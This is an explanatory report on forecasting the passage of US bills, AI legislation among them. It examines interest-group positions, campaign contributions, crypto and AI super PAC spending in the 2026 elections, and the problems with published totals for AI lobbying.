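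How hard each group fights depends on the value it places on winning, divided by its cost of effort. This ratio is V for the friendly group and W for its opponent. In the standard solution to this kind of contest, if V is larger than W, the friendly group wins with probability 1 − W/(2V) and has an expected gain proportional to V − W. If V is twice W, it wins 75 percent of the time. If V is smaller than W, its expected gain is zero, because its expected costs equal its expected winnings.

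The friendly group therefore makes a proposal only when it would be the stronger side. The legislator doesn't pay for the fight and so may go ahead with a bill that the group expects to lose. Bills from groups then pass more often, even if the groups' involvement did nothing to improve them.

The model leaves out committees, amendments and the President, and Bos doesn't test it against data. Still, the explanation is plausible, and a forecaster can use it. If experienced lobbyists avoid hopeless bills, a forecaster can infer something about what they know from their decision to back one. Support would be less informative when a group backs a bill mainly to please its members or donors, since that takes few resources and doesn't require a realistic chance of success.

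### How this fits with the weak results for money

In the study of 98 lobbying issues, the side with more lobbying money won only 52 percent of the time. The study recorded which side each group was on, so the missing positions in lobbying reports can't explain that result. Lorenz also knew the sides and found no clear link between campaign money and committee consideration. Even if Congress required lobbyists to report their positions, the difference in spending between the sides might still predict outcomes poorly.

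Dollar totals don't show which side groups take or how varied a bill's supporters are. Three hypothetical bills could each attract $3 million in lobbying. Ten chip companies support the first, while chip companies, unions, universities and hospitals support the second. Nobody opposes either bill, which the state results suggest is a good sign for passage. On the third, chip companies spend half the money in favour and unions spend the other half against. Lorenz's net diversity scores for the three bills are one, four and zero.

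Earlier research found a similar pattern. Burstein and Linton, whose work Lerner summarises, reviewed 53 articles on whether political organisations affect policy. Researchers found an effect 45 percent of the time when they measured resources alone and 65 percent of the time when they also measured what the organisations did. These percentages don't measure how large the effects were.

Lorenz's finding that larger coalitions do no better doesn't necessarily contradict Gilens and Page, whose index is based on counting groups. Most of their 43 groups represent a whole industry or a large part of the public, so the index may be closer to Lorenz's measure of diversity than to the simple count. Adding the bankers' association to AARP brings in a new interest, while adding a fourth drug company to three others doesn't. The studies also measure different outcomes. A large coalition of similar companies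 might fail to persuade a committee chair and still get its policy adopted later by another route.

None of these studies shows how much groups' positions would improve a good forecast of enactment. Lorenz accounts for the sponsor's party and committee but doesn't test the model on later bills. McGuire and Delahunt test their model on later cases but don't account for how far a proposal had advanced. Until a study combines such controls with a test on later cases, positions justify a moderate adjustment to a forecast, mostly for bills still in committee. Once a committee has approved a bill, the approval probably reflects much of what the positions would have shown.

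### Finding out who is for and against a bill

Forecasters can work out many positions by finding the organisations that name a bill in their federal lobbying reports, then checking other public sources, which often show which side each organisation was on. A good model is MapLight's method of searching each organisation's website, its letters to members of Congress and news coverage of the bill. Letters are especially useful because they are usually dated and often list every organisation that signed. "Dear Colleague" letters can add endorsements that the groups themselves didn't publicise.

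Testimony is another source of groups' positions, though groups may be less candid at a public hearing than in a private meeting. Hall and colleagues collected testimony from 11 states, where committee staff usually record who spoke for or against a bill. In most of these states anyone can testify, and one Illinois bill attracted nearly 90,000 recorded positions. Counting organisations separately from individuals helps a forecaster avoid mistaking a letter-writing campaign for a broad coalition.

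Eight states in their dataset have lobbying registers that show groups' positions on bills: Colorado, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. Colorado's register separates groups that want to amend a bill from those that support, oppose or only monitor it, according to Reinvent Albany. Wisconsin also asks lobbyists to upload supporting documents, such as memos. New York has no such requirement, but a bill before its legislature in 2026 would create one. In California, committee staff usually list supporters and opponents in their published analysis of a bill.

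Companies' positions on state bills can also help predict their positions on federal ones. A company that opposed a safety requirement in Colorado will probably oppose the same requirement in Congress. But it might support a weaker federal version that overrides stricter state laws, so the forecaster should compare the texts first. When a company hasn't stated a position anywhere, a forecaster can reasonably guess it from what the company is likely to gain or lose, as in Meng and Rode's study, but should label it as a guess.

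A forecaster should record "support if amended" as its own category, because a group that takes this position may become an opponent if it doesn't get the change it wants. Hall and colleagues count it as support, which is reasonable for a dataset of millions of positions but loses information about a single bill. They also warn that a group can register as neutral to hide its real view. The forecaster should also record the date each position became public.

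Organisations with no known position shouldn't count as neutral. Suppose 20 organisations report lobbying on a bill, and a search finds eight supporters and three opponents. Supporters lead by five, but depending on the positions of the other nine organisations, the true margin could be anywhere from 14 more supporters than opponents to four more opponents than supporters. A forecaster should look for those nine positions before relying on the lead, starting with organisations from industries that haven't yet appeared on either side.

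## Do campaign contributions and super PAC spending predict what legislators do?

Campaign contributions predict legislators' votes well, but mostly because they reveal a legislator's party, which forecasters already know. Super PAC spending is a weaker predictor. Crypto and AI companies spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races they had spent on that had results by the morning after the election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

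Election money can change a law by changing who wins, but only if the winner votes differently than the loser would have and that vote affects the outcome. Suppose $5 million raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. The candidate has a 90 percent chance of supporting an AI bill, and the opponent has a 30 percent chance. The money adds 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03, expected votes for the bill. If there is a 5 percent chance that a single vote will decide the result, the bill's chance of passage rises by 0.15 percentage points. Spending the same amount on twenty such races would cost $100 million and raise the chance of passage by about 3 points, provided leaders schedule a vote.

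Money could also influence legislators without changing who wins elections. A legislator might support a bill that a donor favors to keep the donations coming, or to avoid becoming the target of a super PAC. If the threat works, the super PAC may never spend against that legislator, so FEC data would not show the threat's effect.

### Do super PACs make winners or pick them?

The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent on in 2026, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

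Ten wins out of 18 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 31 to 78 percent, so Fairshake may have done no better than a coin toss. The 92 percent mostly reflects which races it chose. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) found that crypto groups had spent close to $150,000 on each of 26 seats, a small sum for a congressional race. White calls this approach "back the winners". It may earn the industry some goodwill, but it gives a forecaster no information about who will win beyond what is in the published race ratings.

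Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate campaigns in Ohio show that a single election result is weak evidence of what spending achieves. Brown lost in 2024 after Fairshake spent heavily against him, and the group took credit. In 2026 he ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. Republicans did well nationally in 2024 and Democrats did well in 2026, so the national swing could explain both results.

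Crypto super PACs had a better record in primaries than in the general election. According to White, they spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, with $30.8 million (64 percent) backing winners. In the general election, they spent $69.5 million on unsuccessful efforts in competitive races or for underdogs, and $13.5 million on a successful one in Nebraska. Advertising may matter more in a primary, where voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. But the difference could also come from the groups' choice of races, or from the one very expensive loss in Ohio.

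Expensive defeats are no better evidence than a high win rate. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) describes several from the same night, including the loss of Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas. Journalists choose such cases because the money failed, just as super PACs advertise the cases where it succeeded. A fair test would take all the races that looked equally close before the spending began and compare those with outside money to those without.

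### Predicting votes from donations

The link between donations and votes is easier to test because Congress publishes how each member voted. *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting* (Lalisse, 2022) presents a model that predicted votes on the passage of bills and resolutions from 2013 to 2021 with 93 percent accuracy.

Lalisse started with about $3 billion in contributions from 17,002 donors and reduced each legislator's list of donors to 25 numbers, so that legislators with similar donors had similar numbers. Lalisse left out contributions from party organisations and other candidates because these would have directly revealed the legislator's party. A language model turned the official summary of each bill into another 25 numbers. A random forest then used both sets of numbers and the party of the bill's sponsor to predict whether each legislator would vote yes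 or no.

In the main test, Lalisse trained the model on nine tenths of the bills and used it to predict votes on the rest, repeating this until every bill had been in the test group.

| What the model used | House | Senate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predict "yes") | 59.9% | 77.2% | 60.5% |
| Legislator's party and sponsor's party | 92.6% | 64.6% | 91.6% |
| The two parties and the bill's text | 92.4% | 71.9% | 91.7% |
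| Donations, sponsor's party and the bill's text | 93.2% | 86.3% | 93.0% |

Party alone brings accuracy to almost 93 percent. Replacing the legislator's party with donations adds 1.3 percentage points overall and less than one point in the House. Donations added little information because the donors mostly revealed the party. In a separate check, a model given only a legislator's donors identified the party correctly 97.3 percent of the time.

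In the Senate, the model with donations was 9 points more accurate than always predicting "yes". It beat the party-based models by 14 points, but they are a poor baseline because they did worse than always predicting "yes". The averages in the table suggest that senators cast only about 3 percent of the votes in the data. The party-based models may therefore mostly reflect how House members vote, which would make them less accurate for senators, who cross party lines far more often. This may not be the whole explanation, because Lalisse reran the best models separately for each chamber and reports that accuracy fell.

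Lalisse also ran a harder test, training the model on four Congresses and predicting votes in the fifth. The version with donations correctly predicted 81.6 percent of Senate votes, only 4 percentage points better than always predicting "yes".

Even that gain may not help a forecaster who already has legislators' voting records, which none of Lalisse's models used directly. No two legislators have quite the same donors, so the 25 numbers can identify each legislator. The model could have learned that a particular senator often votes with the other party, without learning anything about money, and a forecaster could get the same information from that senator's voting record.

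Lalisse also added up each donor's contributions over 12 years, so the model could use money given in 2020 to predict a vote in 2014. If donors reward legislators for past votes, the model was partly using the effects of a vote to predict it. A test of forecasting would use only donations reported before each vote and check whether they improve predictions based on the legislator's party and voting record.

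### Why donations can predict votes without changing them

Lalisse calls the improvement over party "the empirical signature of money's independent effect". But donors tend to support legislators who already agree with them, which would produce the same improvement.

Suppose 50 of 100 senators already favour a bill that would help chip companies. The companies donate to 40 of those 50 and to five opponents. Every senator then votes as they had intended. Of the 45 who received money, 40 vote yes (89 percent), compared with ten of the 55 who received none (18 percent). The donations predict the votes well even though they changed none of them, and they would add nothing to a forecast that already used the senators' views.

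Research that tries to separate the influence of contributions from donors' tendency to support legislators who already agree with them has found little influence. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. About three quarters of the results showed either no statistically significant effect or an association between more money and less support. The paper's own analysis found no detectable effect of contributions on votes once it adequately accounted for legislators' ideology.

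Federal policy is worth far more to companies than all the money in campaigns, and few PACs give as much as the law allows. If contributions reliably bought policy, companies would be passing up huge profits. "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that people mostly donate as a way of taking part in politics. That explanation fits individual donors better than companies, which might also give small amounts to get a meeting with a legislator.

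*Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) used share prices to test whether companies benefit from their donations. If a donation buys favours, a company should be worth more after a candidate it funded narrowly wins than after one narrowly loses. Luck often decides close elections, which makes this a fairly clean comparison. On average, the paper found no sign that companies benefited.

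These results are compatible with Lalisse's, but they have limits. One legislator's help with one provision might be too small to move a large company's share price. Both studies also mainly concern contributions of a few thousand dollars, so they can't show how a senator would react to a super PAC that could spend $64 million against them.

Lalisse also suggests a reason for the small gain in the House. House members serve short terms and depend on their party for help with fundraising, so donors may find it cheaper to influence the party than its individual members. If so, a model that accounts for party would hide much of money's influence. This is possible, but Lalisse's tests can't distinguish it from donors giving to the party they already agree with. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting votes, because party predicts House votes well either way.

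### Most bills never get a vote

Most bills never reach a recorded vote, so even a perfect forecast of votes would be of little use in predicting what happens to them. Lalisse found 5,083 bills that reached a recorded vote between January 2007 and December 2021, fewer than half of the 10,964 measures that members introduced in 2009 and 2010 alone. Party leaders generally avoid holding votes they expect to lose, which is probably why "yes" is such a good guess for the votes that take place.

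Whether a new bill passes depends much more on its chance of getting a vote than on its chance of winning one. Suppose a bill has a 3 percent chance of reaching the floor and a 90 percent chance of passing if it does, which gives it an overall chance of 2.7 percent. If donation data raised the 90 percent estimate to 95, the overall estimate would rise only to about 2.9 percent. Donations might help predict which bills leaders bring up, but a model trained on recorded votes can't be used to test that.

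Errors in predicting individual members' votes can also make the predicted outcome wrong when a vote is close. An accuracy of 93.2 percent in the House means about 30 wrong predictions among 435 members, and 86.3 percent in the Senate means about 14 among 100. Some of these errors would cancel out, but the rest could easily exceed the margin on a contested bill.

Lalisse also excluded procedural votes, including Senate votes to end debate, which often decide whether a bill survives. The crypto industry lost its most important bill of 2026 on such a vote.

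### Two crypto bills with different results

Crypto companies were among the largest corporate spenders in American elections in 2024, when their super PACs spent $130 million. The next year, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a steady value. The Senate approved it 68 to 30, and President Trump signed it in July 2025.

The Fairshake model looked successful, and the AI industry soon copied it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as raising a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter regulation, and giving money to actual or potential allies in both parties.

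The industry's next goal was the CLARITY Act, a much broader bill that would set rules for the whole digital asset market. The House passed a version in July 2025. In the Congresses that Volden and Wiseman studied, about 28 percent of bills that passed the House became law under their own bill numbers, so 28 percent would have been a reasonable starting point for a forecast.

The bill then stalled in the Senate, where it needed Democratic votes. One of the main disputes was over government officials' own involvement in crypto. On 13 September 2026, Republicans released a 635-page final offer with major changes on that subject, according to *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (Ng, 2026). Two days later, a Senate vote to advance the bill failed 49 to 50, 11 votes short of the 60 required. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to *Senate fails to advance Clarity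 Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (CBS News, 2026).

By 10 October, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave the bill a 5 percent chance of becoming law, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). No later vote appears to have revived it. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, it will expire with this Congress.

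The industry's spending can't explain why one bill passed and the other didn't, because the industry spent more on the 2026 elections ($170.5 million) than on the 2024 elections ($130 million). Democrats' objections to the CLARITY Act were public before the vote, and so was the number of Democratic votes it needed. The 5 percent price came after the vote, so it mostly reflects a defeat that was already known.

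It is also hard to know how much the money helped the GENIUS Act. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called the bill a "light-touch approach", and a narrow bill with the President's support might have passed without the money. The money may have made some Democrats more willing to vote for it, but two bills are far too few to tell. Anyone who concluded from the GENIUS Act's passage that crypto money gets bills passed would have been badly wrong about the CLARITY Act a year later.

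Donors also adjust to election results, so political changes can cause changes in giving. After Democrats' victories in November, crypto leaders began trying to repair relations with the party, according to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'* (2026). If crypto groups give more to Democrats in 2027, it may only be because Democrats now control the agenda, so the increase wouldn't be good evidence that Democrats had become friendlier to crypto.

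### Leading the Future and Public First

The AI industry has two main super PAC networks. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and Sledge list each network's main donors and the separate groups it uses to support each party.

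| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million, among others |
| Group supporting Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Group supporting Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because a gift for policy work can free other money for campaigns.

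The networks' largest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He lost after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

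The network that spent more on this race lost, so a forecast based on spending alone would have been wrong. But the result was not much of a victory for light regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). If Lasher votes on AI much as Bores would have, the race, on which the two networks spent over $20 million, will make little difference to any future AI bill.

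After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records and race ratings. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash.

The results in close races were poor for both networks:

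- In South Carolina's Senate race, American Mission and a group that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about 4 points.
- In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democratic group spent about $260,000 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican group spent about $857,000 supporting his opponent. Moskowitz won by 5 points.
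- In Montana's 1st district, American Mission spent about $590,000 on the Republican Aaron Flint, who conceded to his Democratic opponent.
- In Nebraska, Public First's Republican group spent about $274,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who won. Crypto groups had spent almost 50 times as much on the same side.

Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost, so a candidate's party was probably a better predictor of the result than which AI network paid for the ads.

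### Why the reported totals differ

Reported figures for AI industry spending range from $29 million to "hundreds of millions", mostly because they include different groups and activities.

The most useful total for congressional elections comes from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, which counts $79 million spent across 68 House and Senate seats by AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate. Adding the $170.5 million from crypto groups gives the $250 million that White reports for the two industries.

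Sledge's $50.7 million covers only primary spending by the two large networks. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gives just over $29 million, but counts only groups that promote AI. That figure leaves out spending by Public First's side, including its $15 million for Bores, and by nonprofits that don't disclose their donors.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) gave the largest figure in July, citing a CNBC report that spending across the sector ran into the hundreds of millions. That probably included money that groups had raised or promised but not yet spent, as well as spending outside congressional races. Four months later, the tracker showed only $79 million in House and Senate races. The larger figure isn't necessarily wrong, because money raised shows what a super PAC could spend, but a forecaster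 shouldn't compare it with totals for actual spending.

The congressional total appears to leave out some of Leading the Future's spending. The group reportedly began with about $100 million and ended the elections with just over $20 million, so it used roughly $80 million. All the AI super PACs together spent about that much on House and Senate races, and at least $15 million of that total came from Public First, so Leading the Future must have spent some of its money elsewhere. State elections are one likely place. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found AI groups on both sides active in them. Some of the money may also have gone to staff, consultants and advertisements that don't support a candidate.

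Even figures for a single race don't match exactly. Sledge reports that the networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's primary, while Sataua's figures add up to about $23 million. The 5 percent share for contested general-election races is also hard to reconcile with spending on Graham, because 5 percent of $79 million is about $4 million, less than AI groups spent on Graham alone. But Sledge's analysis ended before the election and may not have included the data-center group, and Sataua's figure for Graham covers the whole election cycle. The broad finding that AI groups mostly avoided close races in November still seems reliable.

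### What could a forecaster have learned from this money?

The spending indicated fairly well what the networks wanted. Unlike lobbying reports, election reports show which side the spender is on, at least for candidates. Spending $8.1 million against a co-author of the RAISE Act is strong evidence that Leading the Future disliked that kind of law. However, the network had already said it wanted light regulation and a national standard, so the reports mostly confirmed what forecasters knew. They would be more useful for a group with a vague name and no public programme.

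A forecaster could not have used the spending to predict who would win the close races, and even the election results offer little evidence of how the winners will vote on AI. Both networks supported candidates from both parties, often in safe seats. A legislator who accepts help from Leading the Future might agree with it about preemption, or might be a popular incumbent whom the network wanted to befriend.

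Newly elected members also generally don't take office until January 2027, so their election can affect votes on AI bills in 2026 only by changing what current members think is popular or safe. Spending in the primaries could have had that effect earlier in the year. If what happened to Bores discouraged members from sponsoring AI safety bills, the money would have influenced legislators it was never spent on. But members could also have noticed that another candidate who campaigned on AI safety won the seat.

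The networks' caution in the autumn may have been more informative than their spending. A group with $34 million in the bank would normally have good reasons to spend it during a close fight for control of Congress. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. If they are right, the networks' restraint suggested that open support from the AI industry had become a liability for candidates, and a forecaster might slightly lower the odds of a bill that legislators' opponents could call a favour to AI companies. Polls were already showing AI's unpopularity, though. Rouhandeh cites a September survey in which over 75 percent of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

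Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Graham race partly supports that, since her opponent made data centers part of the campaign. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. But Public First had lost its own most expensive race, and its candidate in Florida lost to Leading the Future's. Voters who oppose a data center also don't necessarily support safety rules for frontier developers.

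The crypto and AI industries did not treat the elections as a defeat. White reports that they pointed to their records across all races, most of which their candidates were expected to win. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

Neither network's interpretation of the election results is a good basis for forecasting AI bills. Democrats gained seats across the country for many reasons, and Republicans supported by both networks lost. A better test will come when the new members vote on AI. Leading the Future's spending will have been a useful predictor of votes if the new members it supported vote for preemption more often than other members of the same party with similar earlier positions.

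## What does a rise in reported lobbying tell a forecaster?

A rise in reported AI lobbying should usually change the forecast for a particular AI bill only slightly. The rise can have many causes, most of them unrelated to that bill's chances, and the reports often come out after the bill has advanced or stalled.

### How much AI lobbying has grown

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Its totals for longer periods imply averages of about $30 million a year from 2019 to 2022 and $85 million a year in 2023 and 2024. The firms earned a record $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 38 percent from a year earlier. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) put the figure for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53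 million, up 36 percent from a year earlier.

Both figures come from Bloomberg Government, but they don't seem to belong to the same series. If $53 million was a 36 percent rise, the firms earned about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the "record" they set three quarters later. The method probably changed between the two counts. Anyone who combined the two counts into one series would find a 42 percent jump in a single quarter, although the yearly growth rate hardly changed.

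The next table shows the main companies' spending on all federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. The figures come from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* reprints the first-quarter figures, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures.

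| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July through September, the latest quarter on file, more than any other big technology company. Meta spent almost the same amount, $5.8 million, in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia grew much faster. Their combined total rose 61 percent from a year earlier, to $7.5 million, by POGO's count.

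The rise in reported lobbying comes mostly from companies that until recently spent very little. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent 23 percent more in the second quarter than in the first, while the combined total for seven of the largest technology companies stayed flat at about $21 million.

### Why the totals disagree

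Published totals for "AI lobbying" in 2025 range from $105 million to almost $130 million, but they count different things. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reports that 11 big technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying. That total includes all their federal lobbying, even on issues such as taxes and children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million covers clients in every industry, but only what they paid to outside lobbying firms.

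Leaving out companies' own lobbyists greatly understates their lobbying spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000, OpenAI $330,000 and Microsoft more than $772,000, according to Oprysko. Each amount was about a third of the company's total lobbying spending.

Bloomberg Government's count also includes some money that has little to do with AI. A lobbying firm doesn't have to divide its income by issue, so a $50,000 report that covers taxes, trade and AI may add the full $50,000 to the count. Bloomberg Government's search terms also include "big data", "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses". OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, searched only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" in its 2024 count, according to *AI Lobby Expands*.

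Other groups, such as the consumer group Public Citizen, count individual lobbyists. Its *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on AI at least once in 2025. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one report counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Public Citizen says the number of AI lobbyists grew by nearly 170 percent in three years, but its full report, *Generative Influence* (2026), says that lobbyist "activity" grew by 265 percent. Public Citizen also added data centers to its definition of AI lobbying, which raised its numbers for earlier years.

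Even a single company's lobbying total depends on who counts it. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One puts Alphabet's spending at $5.3 million, while Axios puts Google's at $3.57 million. The gap is larger than what OpenAI spent on lobbying that quarter. One likely reason is that Google files under several names, which Bloomberg Government adds together in its count.

POGO's figures have a similar problem. POGO reports that the three companies spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted payments to outside firms twice, since the companies' totals already include them. Comparing POGO's third-quarter figure with the companies' own second-quarter figures would show a rise of 70 percent instead of 23 percent.

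Some of the growth may also be relabelling. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that every client now "has AI embedded". If a hospital group's lobbyist adds a line about AI to a report that used to cover only Medicare, reported AI lobbying rises by the whole fee, even though nobody has done much more lobbying. Issue One's 11 companies and their trade associations spent only 10 percent more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while AI-related income rose much faster. The two counts cover different organisations, though, so the gap is only weak evidence of relabelling.

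A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by using lobbying totals from a single source and comparing each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year. Those totals may still change after publication. Issue One added $740,000 to its second-quarter total when a report from TikTok's American joint venture appeared on the Senate's website after the others.

### Why lobbying might rise

The possible reasons for a rise would leave somewhat different traces in the reports.

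| Reason for the rise | What the reports would show |
|---|---|
| A bill is likely to pass | Organisations from several industries naming the same bill for the first time |
| Companies fear a bill | The same, but mostly from industries that the bill would hurt |
| A company is growing | Higher totals from that company in most quarters, more lobbyists and more subjects |
| Companies want government contracts | Entries on procurement, contacts with federal agencies and few numbered bills |
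| Chip exports are in dispute | Entries on trade and export controls, and contacts with the Commerce Department |
| Copyright is in dispute | The copyright subject code, used by music and publishing groups as well as AI companies |

The first two are the hardest to tell apart, because federal reports don't show which side a company is on. A company may also spend heavily on a bill it thinks has only a 10 percent chance of passing, if the bill would cost it billions.

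Bill numbers in lobbying reports can reveal little about support for a particular provision, as the fight over preemption (whether a federal law should override state AI laws) shows. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) calls preemption a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, when Congress considered adding it to Republicans' tax and spending bill. Supporters and opponents of preemption would both have named that bill, as would thousands of lobbyists who cared only about its tax provisions, so a count of organisations naming the bill would have been useless for forecasting the AI provision.

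Lobbyists didn't think the boom meant Congress was about to pass major AI laws. In the same article that reported the record quarter, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that an election year leaves "less appetite to move sweeping legislation". Bruce Mehlman, whose firm earned the most from AI lobbying in early 2026, was more optimistic about 2027 and 2028. He told Oprysko that AI and China policy were the two best chances for bipartisan laws in those years. Mehlman may be right, but he sells lobbying to companies that expect such laws.

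#### Company growth

Anthropic's lobbying spending, for example, rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Its report for the 2026 quarter marks three of its seven lobbyists as new, and the company had also hired six outside firms since late 2025. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* found that Anthropic's spending had increased in every quarter but one since the end of 2023.

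A rise that happens almost every quarter can't help much with forecasting. Anthropic's spending would have gone up before most bills, whether they passed or failed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A fall, or a rise far above the company's trend, would be more informative.

A single quarter can also be misleading for an established company. Meta's spending fell by about 15 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, yet Issue One counted 86 Meta lobbyists in both. A company's total includes part of its trade-association dues, so the timing of a few large payments could explain such a change.

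#### Contracts, chips and copyright

Many of the companies that have recently started lobbying on AI want to sell something to the government. Oprysko reports that more than 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026, and that many of them weren't focused on any particular bill. Coretsu, a startup that makes AI tools for government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in one quarter. Only Microsoft paid outside firms more for AI lobbying. Other newcomers just wanted to keep up, and Hoefer described much of the work as "companies trying to understand what's coming and make sure they're not blindsided".

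Chip sales to China explain much of Nvidia's increase. The company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, while the government was blocking it from selling its most advanced AI chips there. President Trump relaxed the ban in July and lifted it in December, and neither step required a new law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* adds that lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defense bill. Whether or not the lobbying influenced these decisions, a forecaster who took it as a sign that Congress would pass a chip law would have been wrong.

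Total spending on AI lobbying includes money from both sides of the copyright dispute. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger protection against AI companies that train on its members' music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia paid outside firms. OpenAI also reported lobbying on copyright. If both sides doubled their spending, the total would rise sharply but wouldn't show which side was ahead.

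#### What changed in Anthropic's reports

Comparing two reports from the same company can sometimes help explain why its spending rose. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House. In the second, it added the Commerce and Treasury departments. Axios reports that Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which took its models offline and led to a scramble to negotiate. Some of the 26 percent rise in Anthropic's spending between those quarters therefore probably went toward a dispute with the administration.

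The number of bills that Anthropic named also rose, from three to 12, but this may be partly because new bills had been introduced. The Senate numbers its bills in order, and the first report already named S. 4046. Only three of the nine additions have lower Senate numbers: the Chip Security Act (S. 1705), the GUARD Act (S. 3062) and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108). Those three were certainly before Congress when Anthropic left them out of its first report. Most of the other six may have been introduced after that report.

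The three older bills are the more interesting additions for a forecaster. A company may name a new bill just because someone has introduced it, but when it starts naming a months-old bill, something may have changed, such as a planned markup or a new version of the text. The company could also have been lobbying on the bill all along under a vague entry like "Artificial Intelligence Legislation", so the addition is a reason to check the bill's status before raising the forecast by much.

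### Reports that arrive too late

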